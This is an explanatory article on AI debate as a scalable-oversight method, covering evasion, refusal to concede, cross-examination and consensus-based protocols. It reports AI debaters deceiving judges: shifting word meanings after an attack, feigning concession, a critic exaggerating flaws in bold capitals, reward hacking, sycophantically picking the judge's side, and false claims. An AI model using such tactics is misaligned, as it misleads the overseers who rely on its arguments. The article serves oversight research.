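# How AI debate protocols deal with debaters who refuse to concede or evade the question

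## What is an AI debate, and what counts as evading or refusing to concede?

AI debate is a method of training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdict is then used as the reward signal for training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later researchers have changed many of its details.

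Debate is a method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Language models are usually trained using people's ratings of their outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Irving and his co-authors distinguished tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, and for others they can only recognise a good result. For the hardest tasks they cannot do even that, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle to see. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might have flaws of its own, and so might any criticism of that criticism. In a debate, two AI systems carry out this exchange of criticisms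 in front of a judge.

### The 2018 game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so training favours whatever raises a debater's chance of winning.

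The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had used her second turn to propose Hawaii, she should have lost immediately, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural as human conversation, where people learn from each other and change their minds. They accept it because it keeps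 debates short. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it.

Complexity theory indicates how much a single path can achieve. It models the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y from Bob. Longer debates add further layers of "there is" and "for every". H alone can solve the problems in P. It can solve those in NP by checking evidence from a single adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many turns, it can solve those in PSPACE, which are the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing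 power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the honest debater might need exponentially many steps of simulation, and designs protocols in which a polynomial number is enough even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

With real judges, debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 proposal states this assumption openly and treats it as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the assumption holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The evidence since then is mixed. When Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories the judge had not read, judges were right 84% of the time,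 compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) concludes that debate has helped when debaters have information the judge lacks, but that this benefit has not so far carried over to settings with little or no such gap.

### Why the liar has to be held to his claims

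The argument for a false answer contains a false step, and the honest debater only has to find that step and show it to the judge. The honest debater loses this advantage if the liar can move the false step elsewhere in the argument once it is found.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Pressed for details, he claims five primes up to 10 (there are four), and then two primes between 5 and 10. Anyone can check that the only prime strictly between 5 and 10 is 7, but the word "between" is ambiguous. If the interval includes 5, it does contain two primes, but he has counted 5 twice and his total no longer follows. If it excludes 5, the total follows but the claim is false. So he waits to see which part the honest debater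 attacks, then says he meant the reading that makes that part correct. He reliably loses only if he must choose a reading before he knows what the honest debater will attack. The OpenAI team's remedy was cross-examination, in which one debater asks the other direct questions and the answers then bind the answerer.

Irving and colleagues had already measured the value of a binding commitment in a toy game with pictures of handwritten digits. Two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those few pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other lied. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. In the other, the liar named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

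| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The gap is large, but the game differs greatly from an argument in words. The players could not lie about a pixel, and the liar had to commit to an answer but not to the meaning of each statement. In natural-language debates, it proved difficult to hold debaters to what their statements meant. Barnes and colleagues, working with human debaters on physics puzzles, found that the dishonest side often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or called them too poorly specified to answer. Judges lost track of which objections were still open. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice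 varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked a new question to regain control of the discussion. The team made these observations in its own trial debates and did not report frequencies, but they show that skilled people quickly found such tactics once they had something to win.

### One question, five replies

An invented case makes it easier to separate this sort of conduct from honest behaviour that looks like it. Two AI debaters have read the report of a clinical trial. The judge has not, and sees only what the debaters quote. Alice claims that the report shows that a drug lowers mortality. Bob asks which result shows it. Alice might reply in any of these ways:

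- A straight answer: "The table of deaths. 30 of 500 patients died on the drug, and 50 of 500 on placebo."
- A refusal: "I am not going to answer that."
- A vague remark: "Patients on the drug improved a great deal over the course of the trial."
- An attack: "Anyone who needs to ask has no business discussing clinical trials."
- An honest statement of a gap: "No single result does. The report counts deaths and hospital admissions together and does not break the deaths out."

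If Alice answers directly, Bob can ask further questions, such as whether chance could explain the difference or how many patients dropped out. Admitting the gap weakens her case more, because she made a claim about mortality and the report supports only a claim about deaths and admissions combined. She should narrow her claim to match. Either reply still lets the judge see what the evidence supports, which the refusal, the vague remark and the attack do not.

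### Four kinds of uncooperative conduct

The division below is a working one, not an established taxonomy. Each kind of conduct has an honest counterpart that a judge could easily mistake for it.

| Conduct | What the debater does | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Persisting in a refuted claim | Goes on asserting a claim after the opponent has shown it to be false | Persisting in a true claim under pressure |
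| Evasion | Takes up the turn without giving the information asked for, although able to give it | Saying "I do not know", or that the source lacks the figure |
| Stonewalling | Openly refuses to answer or to engage with criticism | Declining an irrelevant question |
| Attacking the questioner | Goes after the opponent's competence or motives in place of answering | Fairly challenging a source |

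Suppose Bob quotes the table of deaths, which lists 40 deaths in each group, and Alice repeats her claim unchanged. She is persisting in a refuted claim. If Bob had misread the table, she would have been right to repeat it, so failing to concede is not a fault in itself. Castro (2021), in *Argumentation and Persistent Disagreement*, describes disagreements that are likely to survive even when both parties have laid out all their arguments and neither is acting in bad faith.

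What counts as refusing to concede also depends on the rules of the debate. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to lie. Many experiments instead assign the sides, so that one debater always defends the wrong answer. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, defends this practice by comparing it to a criminal trial, arguing that researchers cannot assume a model believes the side it picks, so they treat every motive as suspect. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as a debater, they instructed it never to give up its assigned answer, though it could concede smaller claims. The judge therefore learns nothing from a debater sticking to its answer, because the honest and dishonest debaters both do so. Only concessions on smaller claims can be informative. Irving and colleagues also considered using a fresh pair of agents at each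 step of the debate, which would remove the motive to defend an old lie. But the judge would then have to score individual statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than scoring the whole argument.

Whether an answer is evasive depends on what the debater could have said. Alice's remark about patients improving is evasive whether or not the report has a table of deaths, because she has withheld either the table or the fact that there is none. A debater who sincerely says "I do not know" withholds nothing, but a protocol cannot accept that answer unconditionally, because debate would be useless if debaters could plead ignorance on any question. Under the 2018 proposal, judges would reward an admission of ignorance only when the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The plea can also be false. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, one tactic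 for a dishonest adviser with no opponent was to tell the judge that the text held no evidence for the other answer. In a debate, Bob has also read the report and can quote the table if it exists. His knowledge helps less against an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can feasibly find the flawed one.

Leaving a particular point unanswered is only weak evidence of evasion. In competitive debating between people, a team is penalized for not answering an argument. Irving and colleagues deliberately dropped that convention to keep debates short, so a debater need only refute one of the opponent's arguments, even if there were several. Michael and colleagues likewise told GPT-4 that it could ignore objections, at the risk that its opponent would keep raising them. Judges rated its engagement with the other side's arguments at 1.6 on a scale of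 1 to 5, against 2.5 for human debaters. Honest people also fail to engage. When the researchers reviewed the human debates that judges had got wrong, they found a failure to respond to the other side in 21% of them, and listed it among the honest debater's mistakes, though the sample was small (roughly five debates out of two dozen). Stonewalling requires an open refusal to answer a question that matters. Alice could reasonably have declined to tell Bob what the drug costs, but he asked which result supports her claim, and without an answer the judge has no grounds for accepting it.

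Attacks on the opponent are the hardest to regulate, because debate depends on debaters exposing each other. Under the 2018 proposal, judges should punish misleading behaviour once the other side has revealed it, and if Alice tries to manipulate the judge, Bob is supposed to win by pointing that out. A rule against all personal criticism would remove this defence. The test is whether the criticism gives the judge a reason to doubt a claim. If Bob had cited a rival manufacturer's press release to show that the drug does nothing, Alice could fairly object to the source, since his claim would rest on it. His actual question asserts nothing and relies on nobody's authority, so it would be just as good if he knew no medicine.

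## Can a debate reach a sound verdict when neither side concedes?

A standard debate ends with the judge's verdict, so neither debater has to concede. If Alice still insists at her last turn that a trial report shows lower mortality, and Bob still denies it, the judge decides which of them the quotations from the report support. Most experiments go further and forbid debaters to change sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told each debater to argue one consistent line throughout. Their reason was that developers fine-tune models to be truthful, so two debaters who were free to change position might drift towards the same one and word it differently, leaving the judge with nothing to choose between.

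Debates of this kind can correct people's mistakes. Carro and colleagues had people choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, which is still only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. People who heard from a single AI adviser did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). AI judges benefited less reliably from reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

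A critic that never concedes can also be useful in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe experiments at Google DeepMind with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model attempted a mathematics problem, a critic was assigned to argue that the solution was wrong even if it was correct, and the judge decided whether it was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer.

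When the researchers trained a solver without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while real accuracy soon peaked and then fell, so the solver was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on the known answers. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, by writing in bold type and capitals and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible criticism because accuracy collapsed without a limit in preliminary runs.

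### What fixed positions cost

If neither side concedes, the judge has to settle every dispute, including those far beyond its ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports when weak AI judges can do this, using code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, debate made no difference. Those judges checked much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. A debater who repeats a refuted claim would do better before such a judge, who is less likely to check whether the refutation holds.

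The reward also favours persistence. Suppose a debater gains one point for winning and loses one for losing. With only a 10% chance of persuading the judge, it can expect an average of −0.8 points if it argues to the end, but a certain −1 if it concedes the answer. Training on that reward will teach it to keep arguing however slim its chances are. Only a judge who counts persistence against the debater can change this, and that judge must be able to tell a refuted claim from a true one under attack.

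A debater may even learn to pretend to concede. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a version of Claude 2 to argue for either answer to a question about a passage that the judge could not read. The debater learned to open its case for the wrong answer by granting that the right one might look correct "at first glance", then saying that a closer look favoured the other answer. The judge responded well to this. This tactic stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debater.

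The 2018 proposal lets debaters pick their own answers, so they need not defend something they think false, but they may still choose to. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, established the views of four models on 145 contested questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They then described a judge who leaned the other way and asked each model which side it would like to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side, though they were more persuasive when arguing for their own. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment cannot show whether free choice makes verdicts more accurate, but it suggests that the wish to persuade can distort a debater's opening answer as well as its later defence.

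### Debaters who expect to win

In the 2018 game, a debater resigns when it sees no way to change the judge's mind, so it has to notice that it is losing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether language models notice when they are losing, using 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and had to quote the opponent's exact claim before rebutting it. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning.

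Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets should average 50. The bets started well above 50 and rose as the debates went on. Prasad and Nguyen then had models debate copies of themselves, to rule out the possibility that a model simply thought it was the better debater.

| Debates | Average bet after the opening | Average bet after the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
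| Between copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Between copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Between copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

At the end of 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their own chances of winning at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters were also overconfident, putting their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models'.

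The debaters bet on whether they would win, not on whether they were right, and a debater might expect to persuade the judge of something it knows to be false. The motions had no correct answers, and the AI juries that Prasad and Nguyen used to pick winners disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves, so nobody can say which debater should have conceded. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the average bet should have been 50 regardless of who deserved to win, and hearing the other side's case moved it further from 50. A protocol that relies on the losing side to concede would have failed in most of these debates.

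The effect was smaller when Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. The average bet rose by only 3 points over the debate, from 67% to 70%, although the starting bet was still far too high.

### Leaving the debate undecided

If the debaters will not settle the matter and the judge cannot, the judge could decline to give a verdict. Anthropic's update quotes an agenda, drafted by Anthropic and New York University researchers, that lets a debate end undecided when neither side has made a complete and convincing case. The agenda calls this outcome a graceful failure. It is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, since a judge who cannot find the flaw in a long argument need not accept its conclusion.

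This makes it harder to win with a false answer. The update's author explained in a reply to a reader that the judge would have to find the dishonest debater's arguments sufficient and the honest debater's insufficient, and the honest debater would also have to fail at rebuttal. The honest debater's job becomes harder too, which the author accepted to some extent because debate already assumes that the honest side has an advantage. He also doubted that the option was necessary where only average accuracy matters. Anthropic did not try it in its experiments and, for simplicity, required the judge to choose an answer every time.

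The debaters' incentives depend on how an undecided debate is scored. The agenda sets no payoffs, so the ones here are illustrative. As before, a win earns one point and a loss subtracts one, and an undecided debate gives both sides zero. A debater that defends a false answer and has a 10% chance of winning a clear debate expects −0.8 points, but it gets 0 if it can muddle the discussion until the judge gives up. Training would therefore reward whatever produces a stalemate, such as vague answers, side issues or endless requests to define terms.

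Forcing a verdict does not take this gain away, because a baffled judge who has to choose will guess, and a fair guess is also worth 0 points on average. Abstaining does keep the judge from accepting the false answer, which a guessing judge would do half the time. However, it leaves the question unanswered and deprives the honest debater of a win that it would probably have had in a clear debate.

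Developers could try penalizing stalemates. If each side lost half a point for an undecided debate, the muddler would still do better than −0.8. If each side lost a full point, muddling would no longer be worthwhile, but the honest debater would also lose a point for something it could not prevent. To penalize only the side responsible, the judge would have to work out who caused the stalemate, which may be hard if the judge could not follow the argument.

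### Letting debaters change their answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, dropped the rule that debaters must keep their positions. They took the idea from human mediation, where the mediator helps two parties find out what they really disagree about and leaves it to them to resolve it. In their protocol, called Disagreement Resolution, two AI advisers share the goal of finding the right answer:

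1. Each adviser answers the question independently and gives its reasoning. The discussion begins only if the answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's latest reasoning and looks for the crux, which is the disputed premise, step or sub-question behind the disagreement. In practice the prompt tells it to list every concrete conflict and say whether its own argument, the other's or neither is stronger.
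3. Each updates its belief about which answer is right and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and sets out its reasoning again.
5. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise the advisers repeat the process, for up to five turns.
6. The judge reads the result and gives the final answer. The judge may reject an answer on which the advisers agree.

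Jiang and colleagues label an adviser's behaviour at each turn by comparing its answer with the correct one, which the adviser does not have. Keeping a right answer is "persistence", and giving one up is "overthinking". Changing a wrong answer to the right one is "recovery", and keeping a wrong answer is "stubbornness". Stubbornness is therefore broader than persisting in a refuted claim, because the label applies even if the other adviser has not refuted anything.

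The discussion can end in three ways. If both advisers settle on the right answer, the result is a "truth consensus". If both settle on the wrong one, it is an "agreement trap". If they still disagree when the turns run out, it is a "disagreement collapse", and the judge must choose between them. A debate with fixed positions always ends in disagreement collapse.

In one number puzzle, the task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 found (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24 and answered 3/7. GPT-4o answered 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7 and never uses a 6. On the first turn, after reading each other's reasoning, each switched to the other's answer, and Claude called its own correct method "overly complex". They switched back on the second turn. On the third, Claude identified the unused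 7 and kept its answer of 3/7, and GPT-4o switched to agree with it. If GPT-4o had kept its wrong answer on the first turn, they would have agreed on 6 and the discussion would have ended there.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the puzzle as an ordinary debate. GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds. In the fourth round, it admitted that the opposing solution was valid but complained that fractions made it complicated. In the last, it repeated 3 × 7 + 3 and falsely claimed that this used all the numbers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, still chose 3/7. GPT-4o's refusal to concede did no harm here because anyone can check its claim by counting the numbers. Weak judges have more trouble when the refutation is as difficult as the question.

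### How much concession helped

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected 620 questions that two models had answered differently without being told to disagree, with one answer correct. The questions came from the expert-level multiple-choice datasets GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges. In double consultancy, the judge read five turns of argument from each adviser, but the advisers did not see each other's arguments.

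| Advisers | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement Resolution | Better adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average of both pairs | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those ten. Judges in debates chose between one right and one wrong answer and were right 49.2% of the time on average, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. On Humanity's Last Exam, they were right only 33% to 44% of the time. Judges did better when they heard the two advisers separately than when they heard them argue.

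The advantage depended heavily on the advisers. Disagreement Resolution was the best method by a wide margin with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but double consultancy beat it with GPT-4o and Claude. A judge who ignored the discussion and always followed the better adviser would have had an even higher average score over both pairs, at 64.6%.

Disagreement Resolution may work partly by letting the weaker adviser defer to the stronger one, but that cannot explain the whole gain. Jiang and colleagues tested this by discarding questions until each adviser was right about half the time, so that always following one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. The simple average of the published results is 58.8% for Disagreement Resolution and 42.4% for debate.

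Stronger judges reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three judges by how well they did unaided. Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. Their formula for the judge's accuracy suggests why. Leaving out small error terms, it is

accuracy ≈ P(both advisers end up right) + P(they still disagree and the judge picks the right one).

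When debaters' positions are fixed, they never agree, so the verdict depends entirely on the judge. In Disagreement Resolution, the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, which left so few disputes to decide that a better judge could add almost nothing. Early agreement also means that able judges don't see a dispute they could learn from.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A concession helps the judge only if advisers give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each adviser took each of the four actions:

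| Adviser | Kept a right answer | Gave up a right answer | Left a wrong answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 36.1% | 50.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4% | 24.9% | 21.2% | 22.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.1% | 22.1% | 43.4% | 19.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 44.2% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

GPT-4o rarely kept its answer, whether right or wrong. These shares imply that it switched on about 86% of the turns it began with a right answer and about 87% of those it began with a wrong one, so the judge could not tell from its concessions who was right. Claude's concessions were only slightly more informative, with rates of 44% and 49%. Kimi K2 was the most discerning of the four. It switched on 27% of the turns it began with a right answer and 48% of those it began with a wrong one, but it still kept a wrong answer slightly more often than it gave one up.

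The judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not make up for these errors, adopting the advisers' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its overall accuracy implies that more than a third of those shared answers were wrong, and that about six in ten were wrong when GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judge's prompt expressly allowed it to overrule an agreement, but it was a weak model judging two expert advisers who no longer disagreed.

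Jiang and colleagues attribute good results to calibration, meaning that an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They converted high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%, and averaged the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The scores were about 0.1 on turns that ended with a right answer and about 0.5 on turns that ended with a wrong one. But an adviser that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The reported scores therefore look much like those of advisers who are often confident whether or not they are right, which fits what Prasad and Nguyen found in debates.

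This also weakens the theoretical case for the method. Jiang and colleagues prove that the advisers agree on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse adviser's calibration score. The guarantee exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625, and on their three-step scale that is the lowest score an adviser can get. Averaged over all actions, the four advisers scored between 0.24 and 0.27. The proof gives no guarantee for models like these, so the case for Disagreement Resolution rests on the experiments.

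Those experiments used advisers that were trying to help. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a fundamentally dishonest model would leave debate and Disagreement Resolution "similarly vulnerable", but they did not test this. In their closest test, they instructed one adviser to flatter the other and win its agreement as fast as possible. On 126 GPQA questions, 85 or 86 verdicts were correct, depending on which adviser received the instruction, compared with 85 without it. That is mildly reassuring, but telling a model to flatter is a weak substitute for testing one that has learned to deceive.

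They also trained no models, and training could undo the cooperation that the method relies on. If developers rewarded an adviser whenever the judge accepted its original answer, it would have the same incentive as a debater to keep defending that answer. If developers rewarded agreement, the advisers would learn to agree quickly, whether or not the answer was right.

There is some evidence that whoever has the right answer is more likely to give way. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss a debate before deciding. When the judges on a panel were alike, a lone dissenter with the right answer gave in more often than one with the wrong answer, even if the correct dissenter had been more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of dissimilar judges, so the finding may not apply to two different models talking to each other.

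A rough calculation suggests that a dishonest adviser would do more damage in Disagreement Resolution than in debate. Suppose it never gives up its wrong answer, while its honest partner gives up the right one on 27% of turns, which is Kimi K2's rate and the lowest of the four models. If each turn is independent, the honest adviser has only a 21% chance of keeping its answer for all five turns (0.73⁵). In the other 79% of cases, the two agree on the wrong answer, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly accept it. The real rate could be higher or lower against a lying opponent. In a debate with fixed positions, however, the honest side would still be arguing for the right answer at the end, so the judge could choose it.

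## How can a debater be made to answer, and does it help the judge?

When debaters have fixed positions, the judge continues to hear both sides, but learns little if the debaters don't address each other's arguments. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rules so that avoiding a question puts the debater at a disadvantage. Barnes and colleagues describe such attempts in detail, drawing on their trials with human debaters at OpenAI.

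The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text for paid online workers to read. The team then switched to able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably because the dishonest debater could often steer the discussion away from the flaw in his argument, so the team changed the format.

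### Rules that leave no objection open

The new format divided a debate into rounds, each narrower than the last:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims and has at most 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections, again at the same time. An objection attacks a particular claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. For each objection to his argument, a debater either concedes or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of his argument.
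4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last and narrowest dispute.

Debaters can no longer ignore an objection. They must accept it or be ready to have the debate decided on it, and the judge no longer has to remember which objections are still open. The debaters write simultaneously because Barnes and colleagues noticed that whoever set the framework gained an advantage. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, so the honest side could only attack.

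The team was less sure what a concession should mean to the judge. If a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, the team told the judge to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. It also admitted that this assumption was almost certainly wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, so he will raise many poor ones. His opponent may concede some of these only because fighting them is riskier than accepting them.

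The format also made ambiguity worse, because 250 characters is too short to define an unfamiliar concept. A debater who had to defend one narrow claim could still choose the most convenient meaning after it was attacked. A judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also have to use short, imprecise descriptions.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

The team introduced cross-examination to deal with this. In one physics problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the total displacement increased, and it does not.

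If the honest debater asks the current opponent which meaning he intended, the opponent already knows which step is under attack and can choose the meaning that protects it. The rules therefore direct the question to someone who does not know:

1. When a debater finishes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent picks a phrase from that statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters. Here it might ask whether the displacement is that of the ice alone or of the ice and the air.
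3. The saved copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after the statement.
4. The questioner can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with each other.
5. The questioner chooses an exchange to show the judge. It appears in the transcript in place of an argument and names the debater who gave the answer.

If the copies usually say "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually say "the ice and the air", it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, or if the debater later defends a meaning that its copy rejected, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

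A rough calculation shows why repeated questions matter. Suppose each copy independently answers "the ice alone" with probability p and gives the other answer the rest of the time. After k questions, the probability that the questioner has heard both answers is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With ten questions, the chance of getting conflicting answers is 99.8% if the copies are evenly split and 65% if nine in ten give the same answer. To avoid exposure, a debater has to settle on one meaning in advance. An honest debater who words things carelessly is also at risk. If it misspeaks 5% of the time, ten questions have a 40% chance of producing at least one slip, and the opponent may show the judge only the slip. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this risk but give the judge more to read.

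Barnes and colleagues prove that, in theory, cross-examination extends the problems a debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose positive answers have evidence, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm could check in exponential time.

In the proof, the dishonest debater lies about the result of an enormous computation. The state of the computation is too large for the judge to read, so the debater can describe it vaguely and decide on the details later. But the honest debater can ask an early copy of the dishonest debater for any single bit of any intermediate state. If the copies usually give the same answers, those answers determine the whole computation. The honest debater can then repeatedly narrow the computation to the half that contains an error, until only one step remains. If the dishonest debater keeps to the copies' answers, the judge can see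 that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks the early copies about that bit until one of them contradicts it. The proof assumes that each debater knows how the other will answer, because they are copies of each other.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also uses the term "cross-examination", but for a formal game in which one debater states a probability and the other accepts or disputes it. Neither debater asks questions in words.

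### What cross-examination requires

When the debaters are language models, the system can easily copy one by running the same model again on the transcript up to the statement in question. If the debater reasoned in private before speaking, the system would have to restore that reasoning too, or an honest debater might interpret its own phrase differently the second time. The system also needs an exact record of who said what. Barnes and colleagues let debaters label a piece of text with a number and refer back to it, and the judge could trust that the number stood for those exact words.

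People cannot be copied, so the team designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the round where the opponent made the original statement. The opponent confirms his answer, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back to prevent the debate from ending.

The second substitute, which was untested when the researchers described it, uses teams of two. If Ann suspects that Ben has adapted an answer to suit the debate, Ben's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Ann's partner then reads everything, including both answers, and guesses which one came from Ben's partner. If the guess is correct, Ann's team wins. A reader pointed out in the comments that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even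 chance of winning should make the accusation. Another suggestion was to ask Ben and his partner a yes-or-no question and let Ann win if their answers differed. But honest partners might disagree about an obscure enough question, and dishonest ones could agree beforehand to always say yes.

AI copies might also coordinate. A dishonest debater wants to be consistent with its own earlier copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Partners lose unless they choose the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one team would always want to change its strategy, and that training on it could be unstable.

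### Consistent lies and consistent refusals

Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes position, but it does much less against a consistent lie. Suppose the trial report lists 40 deaths in each group, but every copy of Alice says there were 30 on the drug and 50 on placebo. Bob can question a hundred copies without finding a contradiction. His questions do commit Alice to a specific claim, and he can win by quoting the table, but he needs the evidence and a judge who can follow it. If the argument is too long or confusing for either debater to find the error, consistent answers may even make the false claim look stronger.

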